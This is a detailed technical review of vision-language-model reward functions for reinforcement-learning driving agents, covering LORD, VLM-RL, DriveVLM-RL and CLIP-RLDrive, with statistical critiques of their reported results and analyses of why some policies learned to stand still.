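If the agent's car is travelling at 25 metres per second and the car 20 metres ahead is travelling at 20, the time to collision is 4 seconds, and the program writes that a collision will happen in 4 seconds. If the gap is 30 metres, the time is 6 seconds, which is over the 5-second limit, so the program writes "No foreseeable collision in 5s." It also writes conditional warnings about the neighbouring lanes, such as that a lane change to the left would lead to a collision. It ignores any car further away than the agent's car would travel in five seconds.

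So the text version contains a hand-built safety measure. People chose to describe time to collision, set the limit at five seconds and decided which lanes count. SentenceBERT only has to turn an already written warning into a number. A designer could skip the sentence and subtract a penalty whenever the time to collision is short, but Ye and colleagues don't compare their method with that. Good results from the text version are therefore weak evidence that a pretrained model can recognise danger.

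Ye and colleagues also checked the rewards directly by plotting them against the distance to the car in front and the difference in speed. All three versions gave lower rewards to collisions. In states without a collision, the reward mostly fell as the time to collision shortened, especially when the car in front was close and the agent was gaining on it. The pattern was less clear when the car in front was far off or pulling away. Some collisions happened in those states too, probably with cars in other lanes, which the plot doesn't cover. The check was done by eye on the simulator's own traffic, but it suggests that the models respond to something related to danger.

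### The test on the highway

Ye and colleagues trained all their own policies on a four-lane road with a traffic density of 2. They tested them on the same road and on five-lane roads with densities of 2.5 and 3. *ADRD* (2025), a later study in the same simulator, explains that the density setting reflects the number of vehicles per unit length of lane. This is a fairly mild test of generalisation, since the road is still a straight highway and the commands are the same.

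The policy receives the positions, speeds and headings of up to 33 vehicles as numbers, and picks from commands to change lane or speed. It does not receive the pictures or the text. The learning algorithm is the standard Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Each test consists of 17 episodes of 30 seconds, and an episode succeeds if the car reaches the end without a collision.

The hand-built reward in the comparison comes from GRAD, a driving method that Xi and Sukthankar published in 2022. It gives 0.2 for every step survived, plus a speed bonus of up to 0.8 that rises linearly between 20 and 40 metres per second. The constant reward keeps only the survival part. DiLu, the last baseline, has no reward because a language model does the driving.

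| Method | Success, 4 lanes, density 2 | Success, 5 lanes, density 2.5 | Success, 5 lanes, density 3 | Mean distance at density 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LORD, image | 100% | 88.24% | 64.71% | 578 m |
| LORD, video | 100% | 88.24% | 82.35% | 600 m |
| LORD, text | 100% | 94.12% | 58.82% | 493 m |
| LORD, text plus speed term | 94.12% | – | 64.71% | 716 m |
| GRAD | 94.12% | 88.24% | 58.82% | 665 m |
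| Constant reward | 100% | 88.24% | 52.94% | 424 m |
| DiLu | 70% | 65% | 35% | – |

The two easier settings hardly distinguish between the rewards. The constant reward contains no information about traffic, yet a policy trained with it completed all 17 episodes in the training setting and 15 of 17 at density 2.5. LORD's image and video versions got the same results.

The distances suggest how the policy trained on the constant reward managed this. In the training setting, it covered 610 metres in 30 seconds, an average of 20.3 metres per second, and the lowest speed the car can select is 20. The policy had apparently learned to drive as slowly as possible, which works well when the other cars are moving at a similar speed or faster. LORD's three policies were only slightly faster, averaging between 21 and 23 metres per second, while GRAD's averaged at least 31. At density 3, the traffic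 is tighter and slower, so a car that can't go below 20 metres per second probably has to change lanes to avoid hitting the one in front. A reward that responds to traffic should therefore help most in this setting.

The video version looks better there, with 14 successes against 10 for GRAD and 9 for the constant reward, but 17 episodes is a small sample. If two policies were equally good, the probability of a gap at least as large as 14 against 10 would be about 0.26 by Fisher's exact test. A result of 14 out of 17 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 57% to 96%, and 10 out of 17 with anything from 33% to 82%. The video version is also the best of three, and the best of three noisy results tends to look better than it is. If the true rates were 82% and 59%, a good chance of detecting the difference would require around 60 episodes per policy.

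Success rates also favour slow cars, which meet less traffic in 30 seconds. Distance driven per crash, calculated from the mean distance and the number of failures, might be a fairer measure. At density 3, GRAD's policy and the policy from LORD's image version both crashed about once every 1.6 kilometres. The distance was 1.2 kilometres for the text version and 0.9 for the constant reward. It was 3.4 kilometres for the video version, but that figure is based on three crashes.

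Ye and colleagues conclude that LORD generalises better than the other methods. If generalisation is measured by the fall in success rate from the training setting to the hardest one, only LORD's video version supports that conclusion. It lost 18 percentage points, while GRAD and LORD's image version each lost 35 and LORD's text version lost 41.

### Adding speed back in

GRAD's policy drove farther than all three basic LORD policies in every setting. Ye and colleagues suspected this was simply because GRAD's reward includes speed, so they added a speed term to the text version. At density 3, its distance rose from 493 to 716 metres, compared with GRAD's 665, and its successful episodes rose from 10 to 11.

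The explanation seems right, but the result also shows that the two rewards lead to similar performance once both include speed. In the training setting, the two policies had the same success rate and covered 926 and 930 metres. At the hardest setting, they differed by one episode out of 17. Adding a speed term also means that someone has to decide how to weigh speed against safety, the kind of choice a pretrained reward was supposed to make unnecessary.

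GRAD is also a fairly weak hand-built baseline for safety, because it has no collision penalty. At one step per second, a car earns 1.0 per second at top speed and 0.2 at the lowest speed. A car that drives at top speed and crashes after 6 seconds therefore earns as much as one that survives all 30 seconds at the lowest speed. Knox and colleagues found this sort of ordering in most of the driving rewards they examined. Highway-env's default reward, by contrast, subtracts a point for a collision. A hand-built formula with a collision penalty, or one based on time to collision, would have been a harder test for LORD, but the comparison includes neither.

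### How far to trust the baselines

*DiLu* (Wen, Fu and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which a program turns the traffic into text and GPT-3.5 chooses a command once per simulated second, though each decision took 5 to 10 seconds of real time. The prompt includes a few similar situations from a memory of earlier drives. After a crash, GPT-4 looks for the mistake and adds a corrected decision to the memory. Without any memories, GPT-3.5 never completed an episode and usually crashed within five steps. Both are 2023 models, so DiLu's low scores indicate little about how well a current language model could drive.

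The DiLu figures in the comparison almost certainly come from Wen and colleagues' paper rather than from a new run. Wen and colleagues report 70% in the training setting and 35% in the hardest one, and no number of successes out of 17 gives exactly 70%. They used 10 test scenarios per setting and left most of the simulator's options at their defaults, while Ye and colleagues set the car's speeds between 20 and 40 metres per second. The gap between LORD and DiLu may therefore partly reflect different test conditions.

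GRAD did much worse in a separate test in Wen and colleagues' paper than in Ye and colleagues' test. In Wen and colleagues' test, it succeeded in 69% of episodes in the training setting, and its success rate fell by 85%, to about 10%, in the hardest one. Ye and colleagues reported 94% and 59%. The reward has the same form in both papers, but Wen and colleagues let the car choose speeds from 10 to 32 and scaled the speed reward to match. It isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the speeds rather than other details of training. But the same baseline's success rate in the hardest setting differs by nearly 50 percentage points between the two papers, about twice the gap between LORD's video version and GRAD.

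Even the ranking of the methods changes between studies. *ADRD* tested DiLu against a policy trained with PPO at the same three densities, though with six lanes in the densest traffic. The PPO policy, trained on 90,000 frames, did worst of the study's three methods. In Ye and colleagues' comparison, DiLu did worse than every policy trained with PPO on a basic LORD reward, GRAD's reward or the constant reward.

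### Negative against positive goals

In the ablation, Ye and colleagues replace the negative goal with a positive one and keep the simulator settings the same, which avoids most of these problems. For images and video, the positive goal is "White car drives safely." For text, where "ego" means the agent's own car, it is "Ego is driving safely." The reward is then the cosine rather than 1 minus the cosine.

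| Observation | Goal | 4 lanes, density 2 | 5 lanes, density 2.5 | 5 lanes, density 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Negative | 100% | 88.24% | 64.71% |
| Image | Positive | 70.59% | 47.06% | 29.41% |
| Video | Negative | 100% | 88.24% | 82.35% |
| Video | Positive | 100% | 76.47% | 58.82% |
| Text | Negative | 100% | 94.12% | 58.82% |
| Text | Positive | 100% | 76.47% | 23.53% |

The negative goal did better in seven of the nine comparisons and tied in the other two. At density 3, the p-values for image, video and text are about 0.08, 0.26 and 0.08, so none is convincing alone. Together, the negative goals had 35 successes out of 51 and the positive goals had 19, which gives a p-value of about 0.003. At density 2.5, the totals are 46 and 34, with a p-value just under 0.01. This is much stronger evidence than anything in the comparison with GRAD.

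The evidence is still weaker than the p-value suggests. The 51 episodes on each side come from only three trained policies, each tested on the same 17 random seeds. Reinforcement learning can produce quite different policies from the same reward when the training seed changes. More test episodes measure a policy more precisely, but they can't show whether another policy trained on the same reward would behave the same way. Counting policies instead of episodes, negative goals won three out of three at density 3, which would happen one time in eight if the goals were equally good. Ye and colleagues report one result per reward, with no repeated training runs. Several training runs for each goal would test the difference better than more episodes would.

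At density 3, positive goals succeeded in 37% of episodes, the constant reward in 53% and negative goals in 69%. So about half of the gap between positive and negative goals seems to come from positive goals doing worse than an uninformative reward. The difference between negative goals and the constant reward could be chance, because the constant reward has only 17 episodes. The clearest case of harm is the image version with a positive goal, which completed 12 of 17 episodes in the training setting, where the constant reward completed all 17.

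Ye and colleagues think that the positive goals taught the car to speed up without teaching it to avoid collisions. The image results fit this. At density 2.5, the policy with the positive goal scored higher on GRAD's reward, which favours speed, but it completed only 8 episodes, while the policy with the negative goal completed 15. It isn't obvious why CLIP would connect "drives safely" with faster driving, particularly since a still picture doesn't show speed. Perhaps a car that keeps overtaking spends more time with open road around it, and CLIP matches the sentence to open road.

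### What else changed along with the sentence

Replacing "collides" with "drives safely" changes the reward formula as well as making the goal positive. Suppose the cosines are all around 0.25 and the scene shifts them by at most 0.05. With a negative goal, each step survived earns about 0.75, or 15 times the largest shift. With a positive goal, it earns about 0.25, or 5 times the largest shift. The negative reward is therefore closer to a constant survival reward, which we know works well on the easier roads. Adding 0.5 to the positive reward at every step would make the two survival bonuses roughly equal, so any remaining difference would be easier to attribute to the sentences.

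The sentences also differ in how concrete they are. Ye and colleagues argue that one can picture a collision but not safe driving. That supports using concrete goals, which need not be negative. "White car with a long empty road ahead" is positive and describes a scene that a camera could easily show. "White car drives dangerously" is negative and about as vague as "drives safely". Testing a concrete and a vague sentence of each kind would separate the effect of concreteness from that of negativity. The humanoid robot in Rocamonde and colleagues' work learned to kneel from a positive goal, so positive goals can work when they describe something visible.

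The text comparison is also lopsided because every description the program writes is about whether a collision is coming. "A collision is happening" shares its subject and most of its wording with the warnings, while "Ego is driving safely" doesn't closely resemble any of the descriptions. A positive goal written in the same style, such as "No collision is foreseeable", would have had a better chance. This mismatch in wording may explain much of the text version's gap, which is one of the largest in the ablation (10 successes against 4 at density 3).

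"Drive safely" seems to be a bad goal for these models, and a sentence describing a collision seems to be a better one. We don't yet know whether negative goals are better in general. In the abstract for *LORD* at WACV, a computer vision conference, Ye, Tao and colleagues (2025) made the same claims and mentioned no new experiments.

### More dangers, and a car that can stop

Ye and colleagues suggest adding negative goals for dangers besides collisions, such as running a red light, driving in an emergency lane and breaking other traffic rules. They couldn't try this in Highway-env, which doesn't simulate such details. Each new sentence would have its own cosine, and someone would have to decide how much running a red light should count relative to a near miss. If the cosines for some dangers vary more than others, even a plain sum would weight them unequally without anyone choosing to. Designers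 of hand-built rewards also have to weigh their terms against each other, but here the terms would be sentences that anyone can read.

LORD's formula can also reward a car for going nowhere. A car parked on an empty road would score well, because the scene is very unlike a collision. This weakness doesn't show in Highway-env, where the car must keep moving at about 20 metres per second or more, so even the most cautious policy covers some 600 metres in half a minute if it doesn't crash. In CARLA, the car can stop, and a policy trained there on a collision penalty alone barely moved. Huang and colleagues, who include LORD as a baseline in CARLA, keep the negative goal but add a positive one.

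## Can such a reward teach a car to drive on its own?

Highway-env keeps the car moving and steers it. In CARLA, the policy has to learn to do both, and the reward must teach it to leave the starting point. Huang and colleagues trained policies in CARLA on four similarity rewards (VLM-SR, RoboCLIP, VLM-RM and LORD), and none of the policies completed a test route.

The car trained in Town 2, among 20 other cars on autopilot. Each episode started with a route between two randomly chosen points, and the car got a new route whenever it finished one, up to 3,000 metres in total. Huang and colleagues ran each method three times for a million steps, kept the best checkpoint from each run, and tested it on ten fixed routes in the same town. They changed RoboCLIP considerably, scoring every frame with CLIP instead of scoring the whole episode with a video model. For VLM-RM, the baseline sentence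 was "a car" and the goal was "a car is driving safely". They also tested LORD-Speed, which adds a reward for speed to LORD.

| Reward | Speed in training | Collision rate in training | Speed in testing | Success rate in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-SR | 0.31 km/h | 0.19 | 0.53 km/h | 0.0 |
| RoboCLIP (adapted) | 0.47 km/h | 0.29 | 0.44 km/h | 0.0 |
| VLM-RM | 0.15 km/h | 0.16 | 0.20 km/h | 0.0 |
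| LORD | 0.08 km/h | 0.095 | 0.17 km/h | 0.0 |
| LORD-Speed | 18.1 km/h | 0.92 | 18.9 km/h | 0.67 |

A person walks at about 5 km/h, so even the fastest of the first four policies moved at roughly a tenth of walking pace.

### Why the car stands still

Huang and colleagues say that driving goals are too abstract for these methods, and that LORD describes only what to avoid. Abstract wording can't be the whole problem, because LORD's sentence describes a fairly concrete event, a collision, and its policy was still the slowest of the four in training.

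Adding up the rewards suggests a simpler cause. Huang and colleagues don't make this calculation, and its numbers are assumed. Suppose LORD's reward is 0.75 at every step, plus up to 0.05 depending on the picture. If the episode lasts $T$ steps, the constant part $c$ adds up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t c = \frac{c}{1-\gamma} - \gamma^T\,\frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is a penalty applied when the episode ends. With $c = 0.75$ and a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty is 75 points, while the pictures can contribute at most 0.05/0.01, or 5 points, over the whole drive. The reward is therefore mostly a penalty for ending the episode. In the same simulator, a policy trained on a collision penalty alone barely moved.

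A policy early in training can hardly steer, so if it drives, it soon hits something or strays 3 metres from the lane centre, and either one ends the episode. The start-up command in Huang and colleagues' published code runs CARLA at 15 frames a second. If the car drives for 10 seconds, or 150 steps, earns the full 0.80 at each step and then crashes, its discounted return is about 62, while a parked car that earns 0.75 per step gets 75. The driving car would have to last about 18 seconds to match the parked one.

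The 90-second limit on standing still probably does little to discourage parking, because 90 seconds is 1,350 steps, and at a discount factor of 0.99 a loss that far away counts for about a millionth of its value. The policy's inputs also don't include a clock, so it can't detect when the limit is near. It could also reset the count by rolling forward briefly.

The calculation fits LORD and the adapted RoboCLIP best, since their rewards are functions of a cosine. VLM-SR gives a reward of either 1 or 0. If a parked car already gets 1, the same incentive applies, because moving can't raise the reward. If every scene gets 0, moving earns nothing either, and the policy has nothing to learn from.

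In Highway-env, the survival incentive did little harm because the car couldn't stop. Training a CARLA policy on a constant reward would test the explanation directly, but Huang and colleagues don't include that experiment.

LORD-Speed, the next best test, uses the same town, policy inputs and frozen model as LORD but adds a speed term to the reward. Its policy drove at 18 km/h, so LORD's policy evidently could have learned to drive but had no incentive to. LORD-Speed's policy also crashed in 92% of its training episodes, so CLIP's similarity to a collision sentence did little to prevent crashes. Huang and colleagues did not train a policy on the speed term alone, so it is unclear whether CLIP contributed anything to the 0.67 success rate.

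Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DriveVLM-RL*, retrained all the methods in busier traffic, adding 20 pedestrians, 20 motorcycles and 20 bicycles to the 20 cars. The result partly held up. All four similarity rewards again led to less than one completed route per episode. LORD's policy completed 0.72 routes and drove 111 metres, compared with 2.77 routes and 807 metres for VLM-RL, the group's own earlier method.

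Huang and colleagues again conclude that LORD's policy avoids collisions by suppressing movement, but this explanation fits the 2026 results much less well than the 2024 ones. In the 2026 results, the policy averaged 15.8 km/h, at which 111 metres takes only 25 seconds, and just 6% of episodes had a collision. Many episodes may have ended because the car left its lane. Or the average may combine runs in which the car drove with runs in which it didn't, since the speeds varied widely between runs.

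### Two sentences and a target speed

VLM-RL changes the reward by comparing the image with both a positive and a negative goal, and by using the result to set a target speed instead of using it directly as the reward.

The positive goal is "the road is clear with no car accidents", and the negative goal is "two cars have collided with each other on the road". With $l^+$ and $l^-$ for the two sentences, the score for picture $x$ is

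$$R(x) = 0.5\cos(x, l^+) - 0.5\cos(x, l^-)$$

Both sentences mention cars and a road, so a picture of cars on a road will partly match both. The subtraction removes this shared part. If a change in lighting raised both cosines by 0.05, the score would stay the same.

Huang and colleagues plot the cosines for a few recorded failures. As the car runs into the back of another, the cosine with the clear-road sentence falls and the cosine with the collision sentence rises, so both lower the score. In a side collision, the clear-road cosine hardly drops during the impact, but the collision cosine peaks and lowers the score. This is reasonable evidence that one sentence can compensate when the other barely registers a failure, though a handful of clips can't show how often this happens. The subtraction can also hide a problem, as it did when the car left the road and both cosines fell together.

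The differences between scores are tiny, so the next step stretches them. The program limits the score to between −0.03 and 0, then rescales it to run from 0 to 1:

$$r' = \frac{\min(\max(R, -0.03),\, 0) + 0.03}{0.03}$$

The whole range is below zero, which suggests that CLIP usually matches these pictures slightly better with the collision sentence than with the clear-road sentence, even when nothing is wrong. This needn't be a problem, because only the relative position of the score matters, but the limits have to suit the model and the pictures.

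The rescaled score sets the target speed, $v_{\text{target}} = r' \cdot v_{\text{max}}$, and the car earns more the closer its actual speed $v$ is to the target. The program then multiplies the result by three vehicle-state terms, each between 0 and 1:

$$r = \left(1 - \frac{|v - v_{\text{target}}|}{v_{\text{max}}}\right) f_{\text{lane}}\, f_{\text{heading}}\, f_{\text{steadiness}}$$

The lane term falls as the car moves away from the lane centre, the heading term falls as it turns away from the direction of the road, and the steadiness term falls as it weaves. These terms are factors in a product, so a car far out of its lane receives almost no reward even if its speed is good. With a weighted sum, the car could make up for bad lane-keeping by driving faster.

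A target speed also makes up for the lack of motion in a still picture. The simulator supplies the car's exact speed, so CLIP only has to indicate how clear the road looks.

### A worked example

Suppose the picture has a cosine of 0.226 with the clear-road sentence and 0.250 with the collision sentence. Half the difference is −0.012, and rescaling gives (−0.012 + 0.03)/0.03 = 0.6. With an assumed top speed of 35 km/h, the target is 21 km/h. A car driving at 28 km/h is 7 km/h too fast, so its speed term is 1 − 7/35 = 0.8. If its lane, heading and steadiness terms are 0.9, 0.95 and 1, the reward is

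$$0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.95 \times 1 = 0.684$$

Slowing down to 21 km/h would raise it to 0.855.

If the formula's other terms are 1, a parked car earns 1 − 21/35 = 0.4 per step in this scene. On a road that CLIP scores as fully clear, the target is 35 km/h and the parked car earns nothing. If the score is −0.03 or lower, the target is zero and standing still earns the full reward, which is the right outcome behind a stopped car.

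This makes driving worth the risk much earlier in training. In the 0.6 scene, at a discount factor of 0.99, a car that keeps to the target speed has to last only about 3.4 seconds to earn more than a parked car earns in a whole episode, compared with about 18 seconds under the assumptions used for LORD above. The reward is never negative, so a survival bonus remains, but a car on a clear road has to drive to collect it.

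One drive recorded by Huang and colleagues shows how the reward terms work together. The car approaches a stationary vehicle at high speed, and its reward stays near zero. The reward rises as the car brakes from about step 40 and peaks between steps 80 and 100, when the car has stopped. After step 110, the car starts moving again although the other vehicle is still there, and the reward falls sharply.

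Huang and colleagues also offer a proof that contrasting goals make the policy more robust to disturbances in the picture, but it gives no reason to prefer two goal sentences to one. The proof limits how far the score can change when the embedding moves by a given distance, and that limit is the same in both cases. It also doesn't cover the rescaling step, which multiplies every change in the score by about 33, so a shift of 0.003 moves the target speed by a tenth of the top speed.

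### Results in the training town

VLM-RL's policies had a success rate of 0.93 on the ten test routes. Two of the strongest competing reward functions were Revolve, which a language model wrote, and ChatScene-SAC, a hand-built weighted sum that favours smooth driving. ChatScene-SAC and VLM-RL both use the Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) learning algorithm.

| Reward | Success rate in testing | Speed in testing | Completed routes per training episode | Distance per collision in training |
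|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-RL | 0.93 | 19.3 km/h | 4.4 | 2.6 km |
| Revolve | 0.83 | 18.4 km/h | 1.9 | 0.9 km |
| ChatScene-SAC | 0.73 | 17.7 km/h | 2.0 | 0.8 km |
| LORD-Speed | 0.67 | 18.9 km/h | 2.15 | 0.9 km |

The last column divides the average distance per episode by the collision rate. Huang and colleagues report a worse figure for VLM-RL, 2.5 collisions per kilometre, possibly because they average the rate over episodes, which gives a crash in the first few metres a lot of weight. VLM-RL still has the lowest rate by their measure, ahead of ChatScene-SAC at 4.6.

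The success rates alone are weak evidence that VLM-RL is better than Revolve. Each method had three policies driving ten routes, which makes 30 drives. VLM-RL would have completed 28 of them and Revolve 25. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would have a probability of about 0.42 by Fisher's exact test. ChatScene-SAC would have completed 22, and the same comparison with VLM-RL gives a probability of about 0.08. Revolve's results also varied a lot between training runs. Its average and spread would fit two policies completing all ten routes and the third completing five. VLM-RL may therefore be more consistent than Revolve, even if its best policies are no better.

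The training results are stronger evidence because they cover more driving. VLM-RL's policy went about three times as far between collisions as any of the other three, at a similar speed. Still, a collision every 2.6 kilometres is a lot, and 68% of its training episodes included one. Its success rate in testing can be high despite this because the test routes are short. The reported distance for a policy that completes every route is about 2.1 kilometres, presumably the total for all ten.

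The comparison may also favour VLM-RL because Huang and colleagues took the other reward functions from papers with different set-ups. Their weights might not suit Town 2 and this policy network, whereas Huang and colleagues set VLM-RL's limits empirically. Tuning a hand-built reward in Town 2 with the same care would make the comparison fairer.

VLM-RL works with more than one learning algorithm. When trained with PPO instead of SAC, its policy completed about 2.5 routes per episode, while policies trained with PPO on three hand-built rewards completed fewer than one.

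The abstract reports a 10.5% reduction in collision rate and a 104.6% increase in route completion over "state-of-the-art baselines", but the two figures appear to use different baselines. VLM-RL's collision rate of 0.68 is 10.5% lower than Revolve's 0.76, and its 4.4 routes are 104.6% more than LORD-Speed's 2.15.

A reader would naturally assume that both figures describe one comparison, but they use different baselines. Mixing the baselines doesn't exaggerate the gain, since the figures would be 10.5% and about 132% against Revolve alone, and about 26% and 105% against LORD-Speed alone. The 10.5% also leaves out every policy that crashed less often because it barely moved or, in Chen-SAC's case, because its episodes ended early without a crash. Chen-SAC, another hand-built reward, had a collision rate of 0.12 at 19.9 km/h but completed only 0.68 routes per episode.

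### What each sentence contributes

To test the contrasting goals, Huang and colleagues trained policies with only one of the two sentences and kept the vehicle-state terms.

| Version | Success rate | Speed | Average collision speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences | 0.93 | 19.3 km/h | 0.02 km/h |
| Negative only | 0.77 | 19.2 km/h | 0.94 km/h |
| Positive only | 0.75 | 19.4 km/h | 1.47 km/h |
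| Both sentences, different top-down view for the policy | 0.78 | 18.5 km/h | 0.48 km/h |

Using both sentences worked better than using either alone, including in training, where the agent completed 4.4 routes per episode against about 3 with a single sentence. On their own, the negative and positive sentences did about equally well. In Ye and colleagues' ablation, the negative goal did clearly better than the positive one, but their positive goal was vaguer than the clear road described here. This supports the idea that a concrete description matters more than a negative one, although the two studies differ in many other ways.

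The single-sentence versions must have used different limits or a different formula. If the cosines are around 0.25, a score based only on the positive sentence would always be above 0, so the rescaled score would stay at 1 and the target at top speed. A score based only on the negative sentence would always be below −0.03, and the car would learn to stand still, but the negative-only car drove at 19.2 km/h. Huang and colleagues don't say what they changed, so some of the gap between the one-sentence and two-sentence versions could come from less well-chosen limits.

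The number of drives is a little uncertain too. A success rate of 0.75 isn't possible with three policies driving ten routes each, because 22 successes out of 30 would be 0.73 and 23 would be 0.77.

In the last version, the policy received a top-down view from CARLA's built-in segmentation camera instead of the one Huang and colleagues designed. This lowered the success rate about as much as removing a sentence did. The quality of the policy's own input therefore seems to matter as much as the second goal.

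### A larger CLIP model is not always a better driver

Huang and colleagues also compared the scores of four CLIP models during one side collision. The models ranged from ViT-B-32, with 86 million parameters, to ViT-bigG-14, with over a billion. The smallest model's score stayed close to −0.02 throughout. The largest model was much more sensitive to the danger, and its score fell to −0.14 during the impact and recovered as the cars separated. However, VLM-RL's limits discard most of that drop, because every score below −0.03 gives the same target speed of zero.

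The policies did not improve steadily with size:

- **ViT-B-32**, the smallest, led to about as many completed routes and as much distance as the largest model, at a much lower speed.
- **ViT-L-14** led to the fastest driving and the highest collision rate.
- **ViT-H-14** led to the lowest collision rate, but its policy moved at only about 2 km/h.
- **ViT-bigG-14**, the largest, gave the best balance of speed and safety.

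With ViT-B-32, a score that stays around −0.02 gives a nearly constant target of a third of the top speed, or about 12 km/h if the top speed is 35 km/h. If the score was this flat on most drives, the policy trained on something close to a fixed speed limit plus the vehicle-state terms, yet it completed about as many routes. This suggests that the car learns to follow a route mostly from the hand-written terms. A better CLIP model would then mainly help it learn when it can go faster.

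The middle two results may be failures of calibration that have little to do with how well these models recognise danger. If ViT-H-14's scores for ordinary traffic tend to be near −0.03, the target speed is near zero and standing still earns almost the full reward, while if ViT-L-14's tend to be near 0, the target is always close to top speed. A difference of 0.015 between models' scores would shift the target by half the top speed, and Huang and colleagues don't mention setting new limits for each model. In Rocamonde and colleagues' kneeling experiment, which had no such limits, only the largest model worked.

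The group's later system, *DriveVLM-RL*, uses the same sentences and CLIP model, but the limits changed again. Huang and colleagues give −0.1 and 0.2 as example values. The system also sometimes adds a second score to the first. Without that second score, these limits would turn the −0.012 from the worked example into 0.29 instead of 0.6, and the target speed would be about 10 km/h instead of 21.

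The size comparison also helps settle a discrepancy in the 2024 paper. One of its two pseudocode listings computes 1 minus the limited score, a value that would always lie between 1 and 1.03, so the target would always be about top speed and CLIP would have almost no effect. The other listing sets the target from the score before rescaling. Changing the CLIP model had a large effect on the policy's speed, so Huang and colleagues can't have run the first listing, and both listings are probably mistakes.

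### How much of the reward is still hand-built?

CLIP supplies one number in this reward, the fraction of top speed at which the car should travel. People wrote the rest: the rule that a less clear road calls for a lower speed, the top speed itself, the two limits and the three vehicle-state terms. They also chose to multiply the terms together. The simulator provides the planned route and the car's exact position relative to the lane. Huang and colleagues' equations also add a reward of 1 for completing the task, but the pseudocode omits it.

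This reward has fewer weights to balance than a typical weighted sum, and it has no term for the distance to each nearby car.

Two experiments that Huang and colleagues didn't run would show how much CLIP's part of the reward contributes. One would fix the target speed at a value such as 20 km/h and keep the three vehicle-state terms, so that nothing in the reward depended on CLIP. The other would calculate the target speed with a short formula from the exact gap to the car ahead, which the simulator provides. If the policy trained with the formula drove as well as VLM-RL's, a frozen model would add nothing in Town 2, though it might still help in situations that the formula didn't cover. The comparison with LORD changes the sentences and adds the vehicle-state terms at the same time, so it can't show whether contrasting goals caused the jump from 0.0 to 0.93.

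### A CLIP bonus on top of an ordinary reward

In *CLIP-RLDrive*, Doroudian and Taghavifar (2024) kept the simulator's hand-built reward and added a bonus from CLIP. Their task is a left turn at an intersection without traffic lights in Highway-env, where the policy can only slow down, hold its speed or speed up. The basic reward gives 1 for an efficient speed, −5 for a collision and 2 for arriving. When the policy picks the command that CLIP suggests for the current picture, it also earns 1.2 times the cosine similarity. The reward isn't zero-shot, because they first tuned CLIP's upper layer on 500 pictures of the intersection labelled with instructions.

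Policies were trained with two algorithms, PPO and Deep Q-Network (DQN), for 8,000 steps each. With one other vehicle on the road, the bonus raised DQN's success rate from 70% to 96% but lowered PPO's from 78% to 38%, with the PPO car running out of time in 54% of episodes. With six other vehicles, DQN improved from 50% to 72% and PPO fell from 56% to 26%.

Doroudian and Taghavifar attribute the time-outs to jerky driving. The bonus may also have contributed, because the car can collect it at every step until the episode ends. A matching command with a cosine of 0.3 would earn 0.36 points, so a car that waits at the intersection for all 30 one-second steps could collect nearly 11 points. Arriving earns 2 points and ends the episode. PPO also used a discount factor of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for DQN, which gives later bonuses more weight.

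## Does a model that reasons over several frames give a better reward?

In a still picture, a pedestrian waiting at the kerb looks much like one about to step off it. They differ mostly in how they have moved over the last second or so. VLM-RL scores one top-down picture at a time, so its reward doesn't reflect this movement, or that of a motorcycle drifting towards the car's lane.

Generative VLMs can process several frames at once and describe what is changing, but they are slow. A large VLM takes 500 to 2,000 milliseconds per answer, according to Huang and colleagues, while a car needs a new command every 20 to 100 milliseconds. Their 2026 system, DriveVLM-RL, therefore uses such a model only during training, and only for some of the frames.

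### How DriveVLM-RL computes a reward

For each stored time step, the program does the following:

1. CLIP scores the top-down picture as in VLM-RL, with one sentence about a clear road and one about a collision. This is the first score.
2. YOLOv8, a small object detector, searches the front camera image for people, bicycles, motorcycles and eight kinds of animal. If it finds none, the second score is zero and the program skips to step 5.
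3. If it finds any, Qwen3-VL-4B, an open VLM with 4 billion parameters, receives the latest camera frames and picks a sentence that describes the risk, such as "A pedestrian is crossing the road ahead".
4. CLIP compares the current camera image with the clear-road sentence and the risk sentence. Half the difference between the cosines is the second score.
5. The program adds the two scores, then limits and rescales the sum to get a target speed, as VLM-RL does.
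6. The target speed and the vehicle-state terms give the reward, again as in VLM-RL, but a collision replaces it with a large penalty.

The second score is

$$R_{\text{dynamic}} = g\left[0.5\cos(x_{\text{camera}}, l^+) - 0.5\cos(x_{\text{camera}}, l_{\text{risk}})\right]$$

where $g$ is 1 if the detector found something on its list and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the top-down picture scores −0.012, as in the VLM-RL example. The camera image has a cosine of 0.20 with the clear-road sentence and 0.26 with the pedestrian sentence, so its score is −0.03 and the two scores sum to −0.042. Rescaled with DriveVLM-RL's example limits of −0.1 and 0.2, the sum becomes 0.19. At a top speed of 35 km/h, the target is about 7 km/h, compared with 10 km/h if the detector had found nobody.

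These limits are ten times as far apart as VLM-RL's, so the same change in a cosine changes the target speed a tenth as much. Under VLM-RL's limits, a score of −0.042 would have set the target speed to zero. The trained car averaged 23 km/h, so either its scores were usually much higher than in this example or the actual limits were different.

### What ten sentences can express

Qwen picks a sentence but doesn't rate how dangerous the scene is. CLIP then scores a single frame against that sentence, so using several frames affects the reward only by changing which sentence Qwen picks.

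In the procedure described in the appendix, Qwen must copy exactly one sentence from a list of ten. Six of them describe a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcycle as either "directly ahead on the road" or "crossing the road ahead". The other four cover a construction zone, an obstacle, an animal and a clear road. Huang and colleagues justify using several frames with the examples of a pedestrian who is about to step out and a motorcycle that is about to cut in, but none of the ten sentences fits either case. According to the main text, Qwen may also adapt the sentences or write new ones, which would help but contradicts the appendix.

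The time window may also be too short to show intent. Huang and colleagues give its length as three frames in one place and four in another. If the frames are consecutive and the simulator runs at 15 frames a second, as in VLM-RL's published code, four frames span a fifth of a second. The fastest pedestrians in the experiment walk at 1.5 metres per second, so they would move 30 centimetres in that time.

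Cars don't open the gate, because Huang and colleagues rely on the top-down score for conflicts between vehicles. Qwen therefore processes frames showing a car cutting in only when a person, bicycle, motorcycle or animal is also in view.

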